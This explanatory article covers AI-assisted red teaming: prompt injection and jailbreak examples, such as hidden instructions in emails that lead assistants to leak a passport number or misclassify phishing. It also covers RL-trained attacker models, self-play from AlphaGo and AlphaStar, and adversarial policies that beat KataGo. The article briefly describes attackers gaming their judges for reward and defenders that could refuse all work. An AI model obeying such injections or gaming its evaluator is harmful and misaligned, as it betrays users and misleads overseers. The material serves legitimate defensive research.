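# AI-Assisted Red Teaming: Training AI Agents to Find Weaknesses in Other AI Systems

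## What AI-assisted red teaming is and where it came from

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find weaknesses so that the developer can repair them before an outsider exploits them. In AI-assisted red teaming, one AI model writes attacks against another, often thousands of them, and a program or a third model checks which ones worked. Developers use the results to measure how vulnerable the target model is and to train it to resist attacks.

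The term "red teaming" comes from the American military. Fabian and Crisp (2023), in *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI*, trace it to war games of the early 1960s that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, developed and the Pentagon used to test strategic decisions. The red team played the Soviet Union, and the blue team played the United States. Computer security later adopted the practice. A company's red team is a group of hackers who imitate a particular adversary, such as a criminal or a disloyal employee, and pursue a goal that adversary would have. Fabian and Crisp, writing for Google, reserve "red teaming" for this end-to-end simulation. They usually call the search for single prompts that make a language model misbehave "adversarial testing", and they assign it to the engineers who build the product. Google's later papers don't make this distinction,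 and much of what they call automated red teaming would be adversarial testing by the older standard.

### Attacker, target and judge

An exercise of this sort has three roles. The attacker writes the attacks, the target is the model or system under attack, and the judge decides whether an attack succeeded. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* gives an example. The target is an assistant that runs on Google's Gemini model and can read and send email. It receives an invented conversation in which the user has mentioned a passport number, followed by a request to summarise the latest email, which the attacker wrote. The attack succeeds if the assistant sends the passport number to an address that the attacker controls.

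A few lines of code can judge this case by checking whether the number was sent. Hateful or dangerous text can't be checked so simply, so Google uses other Gemini models to judge it, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), its technical report on that generation of models.

Results mean little without a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker knows, what it can change and what counts as success. For Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, the attacker controls the email but not the user's request, and does not know the secret in advance. It may see only the target's output ("black-box" access) or also the probabilities that the target assigns to possible outputs ("gray-box"). Since the secret is unknown, a good attack has to work across many conversations. In symbols, the attacker looks for the text x that maximises

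E[ A( M(u, d, x), d ) ],

where M is the target, u the user's request, d the private data, and A the judge's verdict: 1 for success, 0 for failure. The expectation E is an average over all the requests and secrets the attacker might meet. Nobody knows that true distribution, so Shi and colleagues optimise against a stock of invented conversations and then test on others that the attacker has not used.

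The target may be a model alone or a model inside its harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and access to the outside world. Shi and colleagues attacked the model without the extra guardrails Google adds in its products, so their success rates do not apply directly to those products.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose a developer trains a homework tutor to give hints but not answers. A pupil who gets the answers by asking the tutor to play a teacher reading from the answer key has jailbroken it.

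Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions from a source with no authority to give them. Fabian and Crisp imagine a grammar checker in which the developer's prompt tells a language model to mark each sentence as correct or incorrect. A student ends a faulty sentence with an instruction to mark it correct. The model receives the developer's instructions and the student's sentence as one piece of text, and it follows the student's instruction. This is a direct injection because the attacker types it into the system themselves.

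An indirect injection sits in a web page, email, file or tool output that the model reads for someone else. In another of Fabian and Crisp's examples, a mail service uses a language model to sort phishing from legitimate messages. A phisher adds a paragraph telling the model to classify the message as legitimate, in white letters on a white background so that the recipient doesn't see it.

Shi and colleagues count a jailbreak as one kind of direct prompt injection. Distinguishing the two is still useful because they need different fixes. A model that never produces harmful text could still follow an injected instruction such as "forward this email," which is an ordinary request from the wrong source. Shi and colleagues use a battery to illustrate the difference between safety and security. Its safety depends on how often it fails in normal use, and its security depends on how easily an adversary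 can make it fail remotely.

### Counting successes

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts or of scenarios in which an attack succeeds. The two can differ widely. Suppose an attacker makes 100 attempts on each of 10 scenarios, and 20 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, all in the same two scenarios. The ASR is then 2% per attempt (20/1,000) and 20% per scenario (2/10).

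The success rate per attempt does not determine the share of scenarios broken, because the same 20 successes could all fall in one scenario (10%) or be spread over all ten (100%). That share also depends on how many attempts the attacker makes, since extra attempts can raise it but never lower it. Which rate is more useful depends on the threat. If an attacker can freely send a hundred emails, the share of scenarios broken matters more, because only one email has to get through. If the defender blocks a sender after the first suspicious message, the rate per attempt is more informative.

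OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) presents an attacker model of the same name. GPT-Red found a successful attack on the model GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers. The later GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. The drop from 84% to 0.05% is not a measure of progress, because the tests had different targets and the first used indirect injections. The first figure is also a percentage of scenarios, while the second is a percentage of injections.

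Shi and colleagues use yet another measure. For each attack method, they take the single best injection and report the share of 500 test conversations in which it extracts the secret. Because they choose that injection using the same 500 conversations, the figure is probably slightly too high, which is safer for a defender than one that is too low.

### Learning from the score

The judge's scores can also be used to train the attacker. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model tries actions, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it. For an attacker, the action is writing an attack and the reward is the judge's score. After each batch of attacks, the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the higher-scoring texts more probable and the lower-scoring ones less so. Over many rounds, the attacker can arrive at methods that nobody described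 to it. It can also get stuck on one high-scoring trick and write little else, which researchers call mode collapse.

The target can also learn, in which case it is usually called the defender. OpenAI rewards GPT-Red for causing a valid failure, and rewards the defenders for resisting the attack and completing their original task. Without the task requirement, a defender could earn its reward by refusing to do anything. Self-play is training in which a system improves against opponents that are also learning, often copies of itself. Adversarial training is a broader term for any training that teaches a target to resist attacks by exposing it to them, whether people or machines wrote the attacks.

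Some automated attackers don't learn in this sense. A developer can give a capable model instructions and a record of failed attempts, then ask it for a better attack without changing its weights. The difference between a prompted attacker and a trained one matters for understanding what Google has and has not disclosed about its method.

### Why developers wanted automation

Google DeepMind's researchers found their first successful indirect injections against Gemini by hand. A person wrote an injection, submitted it, read the response and revised the injection. Shi and colleagues report that this quickly proved impossible to scale. A model's output varies between runs, so each attack needs many trials, and new versions of Gemini kept arriving. *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025), Google DeepMind's blog post accompanying the paper, calls manual searching "slow and inefficient".

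Human exercises also yield too few attacks to train on. OpenAI says the examples they produce are valuable, but lack the volume and variety that adversarial training needs. Shi and colleagues add that a model trained on a limited set of hand-written attacks may still be vulnerable to unfamiliar ones, even within the same scenario.

As *AART* (Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues, 2023) points out, red teaming also exposes testers to toxic material and wears them out, and it puts an extra burden on people from marginalised groups, whose experience makes them especially useful as testers. The paper also found human exercises hard to reproduce and to adapt to a new product. Google Research reported in November 2023 that its first evaluations had relied on human ratings alone, which were slow to come back and inconsistent. By then it was using language models for much of the rating and sending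 complex or ambiguous cases to experts.

Even a long list of stored attacks is not enough to test a defence, because a real adversary can make an adaptive attack, one adjusted to the particular defence it faces. When Google DeepMind tested several published defences, those that had sharply reduced the success of basic attacks were much less effective against adaptive ones. Testing with adaptive attacks takes continued work, and hiring people to do it is expensive.

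Google says its automated system produces thousands of informative examples per hour, but it still uses human testers. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), its Content Adversarial Red Team ran more than 350 exercises in 2025. The team specialises in human-driven, unstructured tests, supported by automated methods.

### One name, two methods

Google has used the name "AI-assisted red teaming" for two different things. The earlier is AART, which Radharapu and colleagues published in November 2023 as a way to generate test datasets. A product team first has a language model list, for example, dangerous activities, kinds of document and regions of the world. The team prunes the lists and decides on the mix. The model then combines entries into prompts, each requesting a certain kind of text about a certain dangerous activity in a certain place. It also labels each prompt with some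 of the entries used to make it, so the team can check coverage without annotating the prompts by hand.

In a demonstration for an imaginary writing product, this procedure yielded 3,269 prompts. Radharapu and colleagues counted keywords in them and found about 38 matches per 100 prompts for dangerous activities, 15 for kinds of document and 41 for regions. In a set of 38,961 prompts from human red teamers at the AI company Anthropic, the corresponding rates were about 3, 1 and 2. But the human testers had different instructions and a different purpose, and the keywords came from AART's own lists, so the comparison mainly shows that AART covers the subjects its users ask for.

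AART does not train any model to attack. Radharapu and colleagues evaluated the coverage and quality of the prompts but did not measure how often the prompts made a target misbehave. They also warn that datasets written by language models may miss emerging attack patterns, such as prompt injection.

The second use dates from 14 May 2024, when *Building on our commitment to delivering responsible AI* (Ibrahim and Manyika, 2024) gave the name to "a new research technique". Lila Ibrahim was chief operating officer of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika was a senior vice president at Google. One item in their post said the technique drew on gaming breakthroughs such as AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, and trained AI agents to compete against each other to widen the scope of their red teaming. It was meant to help address adversarial prompting and limit problematic outputs. The item does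 not mention AART.

The announcement also contains no algorithm or results, and it does not specify who competes with whom. An attacker might play against a target that learns to defend itself, or several attackers might compete to break a fixed target. The wording fits both, though only the first has an opponent that improves, as in self-play. The general idea of using one language model to attack another predates the announcement. Ethan Perez and colleagues did this in 2022, and one version of their method used reinforcement learning.

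Google has since published much more, mostly under the label "automated red teaming". Shi and colleagues describe several automated methods of searching for injections, and how the resulting attacks were used to train Gemini 2.5. For the agent in its Chrome browser, Google has language models expand on attacks written by security researchers. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a catalogue of attacks from human and automated red teaming, outside researchers who receive rewards, and public disclosures. Google's staff reproduce each attack and check it for duplicates, and a generator then produces variants for training and testing the defences. Gavish describes the automated attacker only as a set of "dynamic, machine-learning-driven frameworks".

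*Gemini 2.5* describes automated red teaming in terms closest to those of 2024, as a "multi-agent game" between populations of attackers and the target. The attackers have black-box access and write in ordinary language. They start from safety policies, topics in the news and past incidents, and the judges look for unhelpful or biased answers as well as dangerous ones. Google used this method to measure dangerous-content violation rates of 43.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 24.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Among the smaller Flash models, the rate fell from 38.3% in version 1.5 to 25.2% in 2.0, then rose slightly to 26.9% in 2.5. Google does not specify whether these are shares of attempts or of scenarios, or whether every model faced the same attacks.

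The attackers are prompted Gemini models that receive the judges' scores as a "reward signal". The term suggests reinforcement learning, but Google doesn't describe any training of the attackers' weights. Unlike AlphaGo, whose training changed the player itself, an attacker of this kind can improve its attacks during a search without becoming a better attacker for the next one.

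## What game-playing systems contribute: search, self-play and varied opponents

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so there are roughly 250^150, or 10^360, possible sequences of play, too many for any computer to search through. AlphaGo, the program Google cited when it announced AI-assisted red teaming, beat the European champion Fan Hui five games to none in October 2015. In March 2016, a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles.

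*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how AlphaGo narrows its search by focusing mainly on promising moves and evaluating positions without exploring every way the game could continue.

### How AlphaGo chooses a move

A policy network is a neural network that proposes moves by giving each legal move in a board position a probability. Silver and colleagues first trained one to imitate people, using 30 million positions from an online Go server, after which it correctly predicted the human player's move 57% of the time. They then improved a copy by reinforcement learning. The copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, which kept it from adapting too closely to the latest version. It earned +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and eventually beat the original network in more than 80% of games.

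A value network estimates the chance of winning as a number from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). When the researchers trained it on complete human games, it memorised the results, because successive positions are nearly identical and share one outcome. Its error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The researchers removed most of this gap by having the improved policy network play 30 million games against itself and training the value network on one position from each.

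Monte Carlo tree search combines the two networks. From the current position, the program runs many simulations, each in four steps:

1. **Selection.** It moves down the tree of positions it has already examined, taking the highest-scoring move each time.
2. **Expansion.** At the edge of the tree it can add a new position, and the policy network gives probabilities to the moves available there.
3. **Evaluation.** The value network estimates the result. The program also plays the game out at high speed with a cruder policy, then averages the two results.
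4. **Backup.** It adds this evaluation to the running average of every move on the path.

The score used in selection is

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(total visits) / (1 + visits to a).

Here s is the position and a is a move. Q is the average evaluation of the simulations that passed through that move, and P is the probability the policy network assigns to it. "Total visits" counts the visits to all moves from s, and the constant c sets how much the program explores. The second term is a bonus for moves with a high P but few visits.

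Suppose there are only two legal moves, c is 1, and the search has made 64 visits, so the square root is 8.

| Move | Q | P | Visits | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.6 | 49 | 0.6 × 8 / 50 = 0.096 | 0.396 |
| B | 0.22 | 0.4 | 15 | 0.4 × 8 / 16 = 0.200 | 0.420 |

The search tries B, although A has done better so far. Suppose this simulation returns a poor result, −0.42. B's average drops to (15 × 0.22 − 0.42) / 16 = 0.18 and its bonus to 0.190, for a score of 0.370. A now scores 0.397, so the next simulation goes to A. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, which here is A, so it would not choose a move with a high average from only two or three lucky simulations.

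AlphaGo's search worked better with the policy network trained to imitate people than with the stronger one trained by reinforcement learning. Silver and colleagues suggest that people pick a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. This tendency would be a bigger problem for a red team than it was for AlphaGo, because a red team needs to find many different weaknesses.

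### Learning from self-play alone

AlphaGo's successor was trained without human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017) explain in *AlphaGo Zero* that human knowledge can be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable. Developers make a similar complaint about attacks written by hand.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give the method. A single network does both jobs, returning move probabilities p and a value v. It starts with random weights and plays against itself, running 1,600 simulations before each move. The rules decide the winner, z, which is +1 or −1. Training then reduces the quantity

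(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term shrinks as the value estimate approaches the actual result. The second shrinks as the network's move probabilities approach π, the probabilities that the search derived from its visits.

Training the network on the search's results works because the search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. For example, the network might give a move a probability of 10%, and the search might raise this to 60% after finding that the move captures a large group. Training then pushes the network's estimate towards 60%, so the next search starts from a better guess.

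AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days of training and then beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. A larger network, trained for 40 days, reached an Elo rating of 5,185, on a scale where a 200-point gap means the stronger player should win about 75% of the time. Much of that strength came from searching during the game, since the same network without search was rated 3,055, slightly below the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui.

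*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. AlphaZero, the program it describes, was given only the rules of each game. It overtook Stockfish, the leading chess program, after four hours of training, and the fully trained version lost none of their 100 games. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook account, calls AlphaZero the first program to show that one design could be both general and strong.

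### Why self-play can go round in circles

Self-play trains each new version of an agent to beat the one before it, on the assumption that it will also beat all the earlier ones. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi et al., 2019) spells out this assumption. It holds in a transitive game, where if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C.

Self-play can fail in rock, paper, scissors if each version trains only against the last. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes a player that prefers rock. Its successor learns paper, the next learns scissors, and the one after that returns to rock. Every version beats its predecessor, but the player gets no better overall. According to Balduzzi and colleagues, such cycles often arise when players move at the same time or can't see the whole state of the game, as in poker.

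AlphaGo Zero avoided this problem. Silver and colleagues report that it learned smoothly, without the oscillation or forgetting that earlier research had suggested would occur. But a system can improve steadily against its own past versions and still have a weakness that none of them exploited, as later attacks on the Go program KataGo showed.

### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II is a video game in which each player builds an army while seeing only part of the map. An army that beats one opponent may lose badly to another. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar, an AI system built to play the game.

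One remedy for cycling is fictitious self-play, which trains an agent against all its past versions equally often. This wastes games on opponents that the agent already beats almost every time. AlphaStar's training therefore used difficult opponents more often, giving each opponent a weight of (1 − x)^p, where x is the agent's win rate against it and a higher p favours hard opponents more strongly. For example, if p is 2 and an agent beats three past versions in 90%, 50% and 20% of games, their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so they get about 1%, 28% and 71% of the games against past versions.

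DeepMind found that training agents against their past versions was still not enough. A StarCraft player may improve by practising with friends who try particular strategies to expose the player's flaws, even if those friends aren't good all-round players. DeepMind built a league on this idea, with three main agents, one for each of the game's playable races, that trained to beat every agent in the league. Three "main exploiters" trained only to beat the main agents, and six "league exploiters" looked for strategies that no agent in the league could beat.

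Vinyals and colleagues trained main exploiters to find weaknesses in AlphaStar's main agents. When an exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or reached its time limit, the system added a frozen copy of it to the league and reset the exploiter to its starting weights. The main agents could keep practising against the copy while the exploiter looked for another weakness. After 44 days the league had almost 900 players, and AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players.

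The researchers compared training methods in a simplified setting with one map and one match-up. Main agents trained without exploiters reached a rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised it to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. Another test compared plain self-play with a mixture of self-play and difficult past opponents. The overall ratings were close, at 1,519 for plain self-play and 1,540 for the mixture, but they did not reflect how much the plain self-play agent had forgotten. Against whichever past version gave it the most trouble, that agent won only 46% of games on average, compared with 71% for the agent trained on the mixture.

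AlphaStar couldn't start from random play, as AlphaZero had. An agent has up to 10^26 possible actions at each step and takes thousands of steps before it learns whether it has won, so random play would almost never find a working strategy. The developers first trained AlphaStar to imitate human games and then penalised it for playing too differently from humans. In a simplified setting, an agent trained without any human data reached a rating of only 149.

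AlphaStar also played under anonymous accounts, so the tests behind the 99.8% figure did not directly measure how well an opponent could exploit the agent by playing it repeatedly, as red teamers would.

### From the board to the language model

Of these systems, AlphaStar is the closest model for red teaming because its exploiter agents were trained to find another agent's weaknesses so that agent could correct them. The table shows how the parts of AlphaStar correspond to those of red teaming.

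| In the game | In red teaming | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Move | A message, email, web page or other text from the attacker | Nobody can list the possible texts |
| Position | The conversation so far, with the target's task and tools | The attacker may see only part of it |
| Opponent | The target | It has work to do besides resisting |
| Win | A failure confirmed by the judge | The judge can be wrong |
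| Policy network | The language model that proposes attacks | It has already learned from human text |
| Value network | A score for how promising an unfinished attack is | Partial progress is hard to measure |
| Tree search | Revising and branching from the best attempts | Each trial means running the target |
| Exploiter | An attacker trained against the current target | The attacker may also be used on later targets |
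| League | A population of targets | AlphaStar's league contained the exploiters too |

Comparing an attack to a sequence of moves works best for long conversations. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023) treats dialogue with a model as a multi-round game, in which the attacker can plan for the target's replies. A prompt injection hidden in one email is more like a game with a single move. The attacker can still search by trying different drafts, but each draft starts a new game.

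### Where the analogy breaks down

A program can determine with certainty who won a finished game of Go. It can check almost as reliably whether an attack has extracted a secret, but deciding whether text is dangerous requires a judge that can make mistakes. OpenAI says its evaluations contain mislabelled examples, ambiguous cases and scoring errors. When it replayed a set of human-written injections against GPT-5.6, the automatic grader recorded one success, but a person who checked it found that the attack had failed.

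Mistakes like this do more harm in training than in measurement, because an attacker can earn rewards by fooling its judge, whereas AlphaZero had no such way around the rules of chess. The attacker can also break the threat model, for instance by changing a part of the target's environment that no real outsider could reach. OpenAI therefore uses programs and language models to check each attack, and gives no reward for an invalid one. These checks serve the same purpose as the rules of a board game but are less exact.

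The attacker and defender in red teaming also have different roles. In Go, both sides play by the same rules, so one network can play both and always have an opponent of its own strength. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) treats red teaming as an asymmetric game in which the attacker writes first and the defender replies. The defender must refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. The attacker can often try many drafts on the target before submitting one, whereas a Go player can't test moves on the real opponent before choosing one.

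A single model can play both attacker and defender, as in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). The two sides may still be unevenly matched, because a model may be much better at one role than the other. If the attacker never succeeds, every attempt earns the same reward, so it has nothing to learn from. AlphaStar's exploiters had a similar problem. When an exploiter was winning fewer than 20% of its games against the main agents, it spent part of its time playing their earlier versions, mostly those near its own level.

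The last difference is the number of possible moves. Go has at most 361 points on which to place a stone. If a language model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a 100-token message has 10^500 possible forms, more than the 10^360 sequences of play in Go. AlphaStar coped with an enormous set of actions too. The harder problem is that AlphaGo's selection formula depends on returning to the same move many times. An attacker will rarely write the same long message twice, so nearly every message would have a visit count of 0 or 1.

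The search therefore has to count kinds of attack instead of exact texts, and somebody has to define the kinds. Yu and colleagues use a grid of 120 cells, one for each combination of 12 categories of harm and 10 styles of attack. They reward the attacker for filling neglected cells, which serves a similar purpose to AlphaGo's exploration bonus. They also criticise methods that reward new wording, because an attacker can earn that reward by rephrasing one trick.

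### What carries over

Red teaming starts with a model that has learned from human data, as AlphaStar did, rather than with an untrained one, as AlphaZero did. An untrained attacker would produce random strings of tokens, which would hardly ever make the target misbehave in the intended way, so the attacker would almost never receive a reward.

Search carries over to red teaming in a looser form than AlphaGo's. OpenAI compared two ways of using the same number of queries to a target, with an attacker whose weights stayed fixed. The attacker either made independent attempts or saw the result of each attempt before writing the next. It broke a larger share of scenarios when it saw earlier results, and this advantage grew with the number of queries. Because the weights were fixed, the gain came from search, not training. The search consisted of a language model reading its earlier results and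 revising, without a value network or visit counts.

Training against an opponent that learns also looks useful, though the evidence is more mixed. In a smaller experiment that OpenAI ran before scaling up, later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every version of the defender, unlike in rock, paper, scissors, where no move is better than another against every opponent. Attackers trained against a fixed defender did well mainly against that defender. Liu and colleagues found that their self-play attacks were 17.8% more diverse, by a measure of similarity in meaning, than those of an attacker facing a fixed defender.

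Yu and colleagues are less optimistic, arguing that when both sides learn, the attacker tends to settle on a few high-scoring strategies while the defender loses its resistance to older ones. To measure this loss, they replay attacks that broke an earlier defender and compare their success rate against the current one. If the average rate rises from 60% to 75%, the loss is 15 percentage points. A test against only the newest attacks would miss this, just as AlphaStar's overall rating didn't show its losses to old versions. This warning is compatible with OpenAI's result, since an attacker can keep improving in one training run while a defender loses resistance in another.

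The case for varied opponents is stronger. In OpenAI's preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders, especially ones robust to different attacks, encouraged it to look for each one's particular weakness. When OpenAI trained one attacker against nine fixed defenders and tried the attacks it had found for each on the other eight, many did not transfer. OpenAI used this variety to broaden its attacker, whereas AlphaStar used varied attackers to strengthen its main agents.

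Google's results also suggest that testing against a single target can't show which attacker is best. *Gemini 2.5* reports the share of 500 scenarios in which each of three automated search methods extracted a secret. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, TAP succeeded in 53.6%, actor-critic in 40.8% and beam search in 4.2%. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro the order was reversed, with beam search at 63.8%, actor-critic at 61.4% and TAP at 30.8%. A developer who had tested only Flash might have dropped beam search, which worked best on Pro.

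Red teaming can also reuse old attacks, much as game-playing systems reuse old opponents. AlphaGo's policy network trained against a pool of its past versions, and AlphaStar's main agents played some of their games against players they could no longer beat. Yu and colleagues store successful attacks and mix them with new ones when they train the defender. They favour attacks that still succeed often, but also retest some whose current danger is uncertain, because one refusal does not prove that the defender has learned to resist.

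## An adversary trained against a superhuman Go program

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned by self-play, much as AlphaZero did. Professionals and amateurs have used it to practise and analyse their games since its release in 2019. At 4,096 simulations per move, it is far stronger than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) describes an agent trained solely to beat KataGo. The agent won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at that setting, although amateurs can beat the agent.

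Wang and colleagues call the attacker the adversary and the target the victim. They chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It had trained against an equally strong opponent that always tried to win, so it should already have encountered the easy tricks and learned to counter them.

### How the adversary learned

Wang and colleagues froze KataGo's weights and trained the adversary by having it play against KataGo rather than against itself. The adversary learned only from its own turns, because learning from KataGo's moves as well would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

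The adversary also uses a modified tree search. A program in self-play predicts its opponent's replies with its own network, which makes sense when the opponent is a copy of itself. The adversary's search instead samples the replies from the probabilities given by KataGo's policy network. This matters when a trap works only if KataGo makes a particular bad reply. An ordinary search soon stops exploring that reply because it is bad for KataGo, and so rates the trap poorly. If KataGo's network gives the reply a probability of 80%, the adversary's search follows it in about four simulations out of five and rates the trap highly.

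This requires gray-box access, which here means the attacker can run KataGo's network on any position but cannot read its weights. The prediction is imperfect because it leaves out the search KataGo does before moving. Wang and colleagues tried a version that runs KataGo's full search at each of KataGo's turns, but this multiplies the computation by the number of simulations KataGo uses. The final adversary did no better with this version against KataGo at up to 128 simulations per move.

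The adversary started with random weights, so it first played early, weak versions of KataGo. It moved on to a stronger version whenever its win rate passed a threshold, at first 50% and later 75%. Once it reached the strongest version, the researchers gradually raised KataGo's search to 131,072 simulations per move.

Training the adversary took about 2,223 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), just under 14% of the researchers' estimate for KataGo. A later estimate of KataGo's training compute lowers the share to 10%. The gap in training games is wider, with about 1 million for the adversary and 57 million for KataGo. Each of the adversary's games took more compute because KataGo searched so heavily in the later ones.

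### Two ways to beat KataGo

The first adversary won by exploiting the scoring rules. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Under the computer rules that KataGo used, a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones, even stones that could not survive. The adversary left such stones in KataGo's territory. KataGo passed without removing them, the adversary passed too, and the adversary won on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo.

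Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. But the patch created a new weakness, because Go has standoffs in which whoever moves first loses stones, and a player who can't pass may have to move. Another adversary learned to set up these standoffs and beat the patched KataGo, though it lost to the original.

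The main result came from a new adversary trained against the patched version. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group, which the opponent captures by occupying every empty point beside it. The adversary places a small group of stones and lets KataGo form a connected ring around it, while the adversary's other stones close in on the ring from outside. When no empty points remain beside the ring, the adversary captures all of it, which decides the game.

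Even an amateur can see that KataGo could save the ring by first capturing the small group inside it. For most of each game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detected the danger only one move before losing the ring.

This "cyclic" adversary won all 1,000 games against KataGo playing without search. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, rates KataGo at that setting as level with a top-100 European player. KataGo lost less often with more search, but the adversary still won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million simulations per move and 72% of 50 games when it used ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on high-end home hardware.

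The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. These results form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors. AlphaGo Zero's smooth progress had given no sign of such a cycle in Go.

### Other programs and human players

Wang and colleagues also tested the adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's replies instead of its actual opponent's, and the adversary, which loses to amateurs, would normally have no chance against either program.

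People transferred the attack much better. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's authors, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server, and also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the ring attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt, a closed-source program from Tencent. Wang and colleagues conclude that someone could learn an attack on an open system and use it on a closed one.

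### Three defences

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network at 32 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the retrained networks, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 simulations, still by capturing rings but in a slightly different way.

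*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether stronger defences would hold. The team, which included several of the earlier paper's authors, tried each defence against known attacks and then trained new adversaries against it.

The first defence was KataGo's own continued and expanded training on ring positions. One new adversary found a different weakness in the network of December 2023. It induced KataGo to give up two stones as if it could then take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position made the recapture illegal. Another adversary found a new form of the ring attack. After Wu added positions from both to KataGo's training, the first adversary's success rate fell from 91% to 0% (at 512 simulations) and the second's from 65% to 3% (at 4,096). Tseng and colleagues then used 293 GPU-days to adapt an older adversary to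 the network of May 2024, and it won most of its games with a larger ring. This was less than 1% of the compute used to train that network, though the adversary's whole training history came to 9%.

For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the latest KataGo. AlphaStar's main agents practised against exploiters in a similar way, but this defence used only a single line of adversaries. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against a frozen adversary and the rest against itself. After nine rounds, it could reliably beat every adversary it had trained against, provided it used some search. It also became slightly weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of games to the KataGo it started from.

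The third defence used a different type of neural network from KataGo's. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging groups that fails on large ones. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, a network that can directly relate distant parts of the board. With enough search, the program played at about the level of the best humans. The original adversary, which had not trained against this program, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 simulations, and a retrained adversary won far more.

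The table gives the results for newly trained adversaries. The last column compares each adversary's total training compute with that of the program it attacked.

| Defended program | New adversary | Simulations per move by the defended program | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
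| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Next in the same line | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Next in the same line | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| After nine rounds | Trained separately | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
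| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The transformer's figure of 467% mostly reflects how briefly the transformer trained, rather than the strength of its defence. The figure also includes all the compute used to train the original adversary. Adapting that adversary took less compute than training the transformer.

The evidence for partial success is strongest for the nine-round defence. Tseng and colleagues trained two adversaries without access to the intermediate versions. Both did well at 512 simulations but won only 4% and 5% of games at 4,096. The original adversary had won 97% at that level against the undefended KataGo.

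Pelrine could still beat some of the defended programs by hand. He needed more than 20 attempts to reproduce one ring attack on the December 2023 network at 512 simulations, but the larger ring worked on his third attempt, with 4,096 simulations. The transformer was the easiest to beat. He couldn't make the two-stone trick work when the program used 256 or more simulations.

### Why the weakness survives

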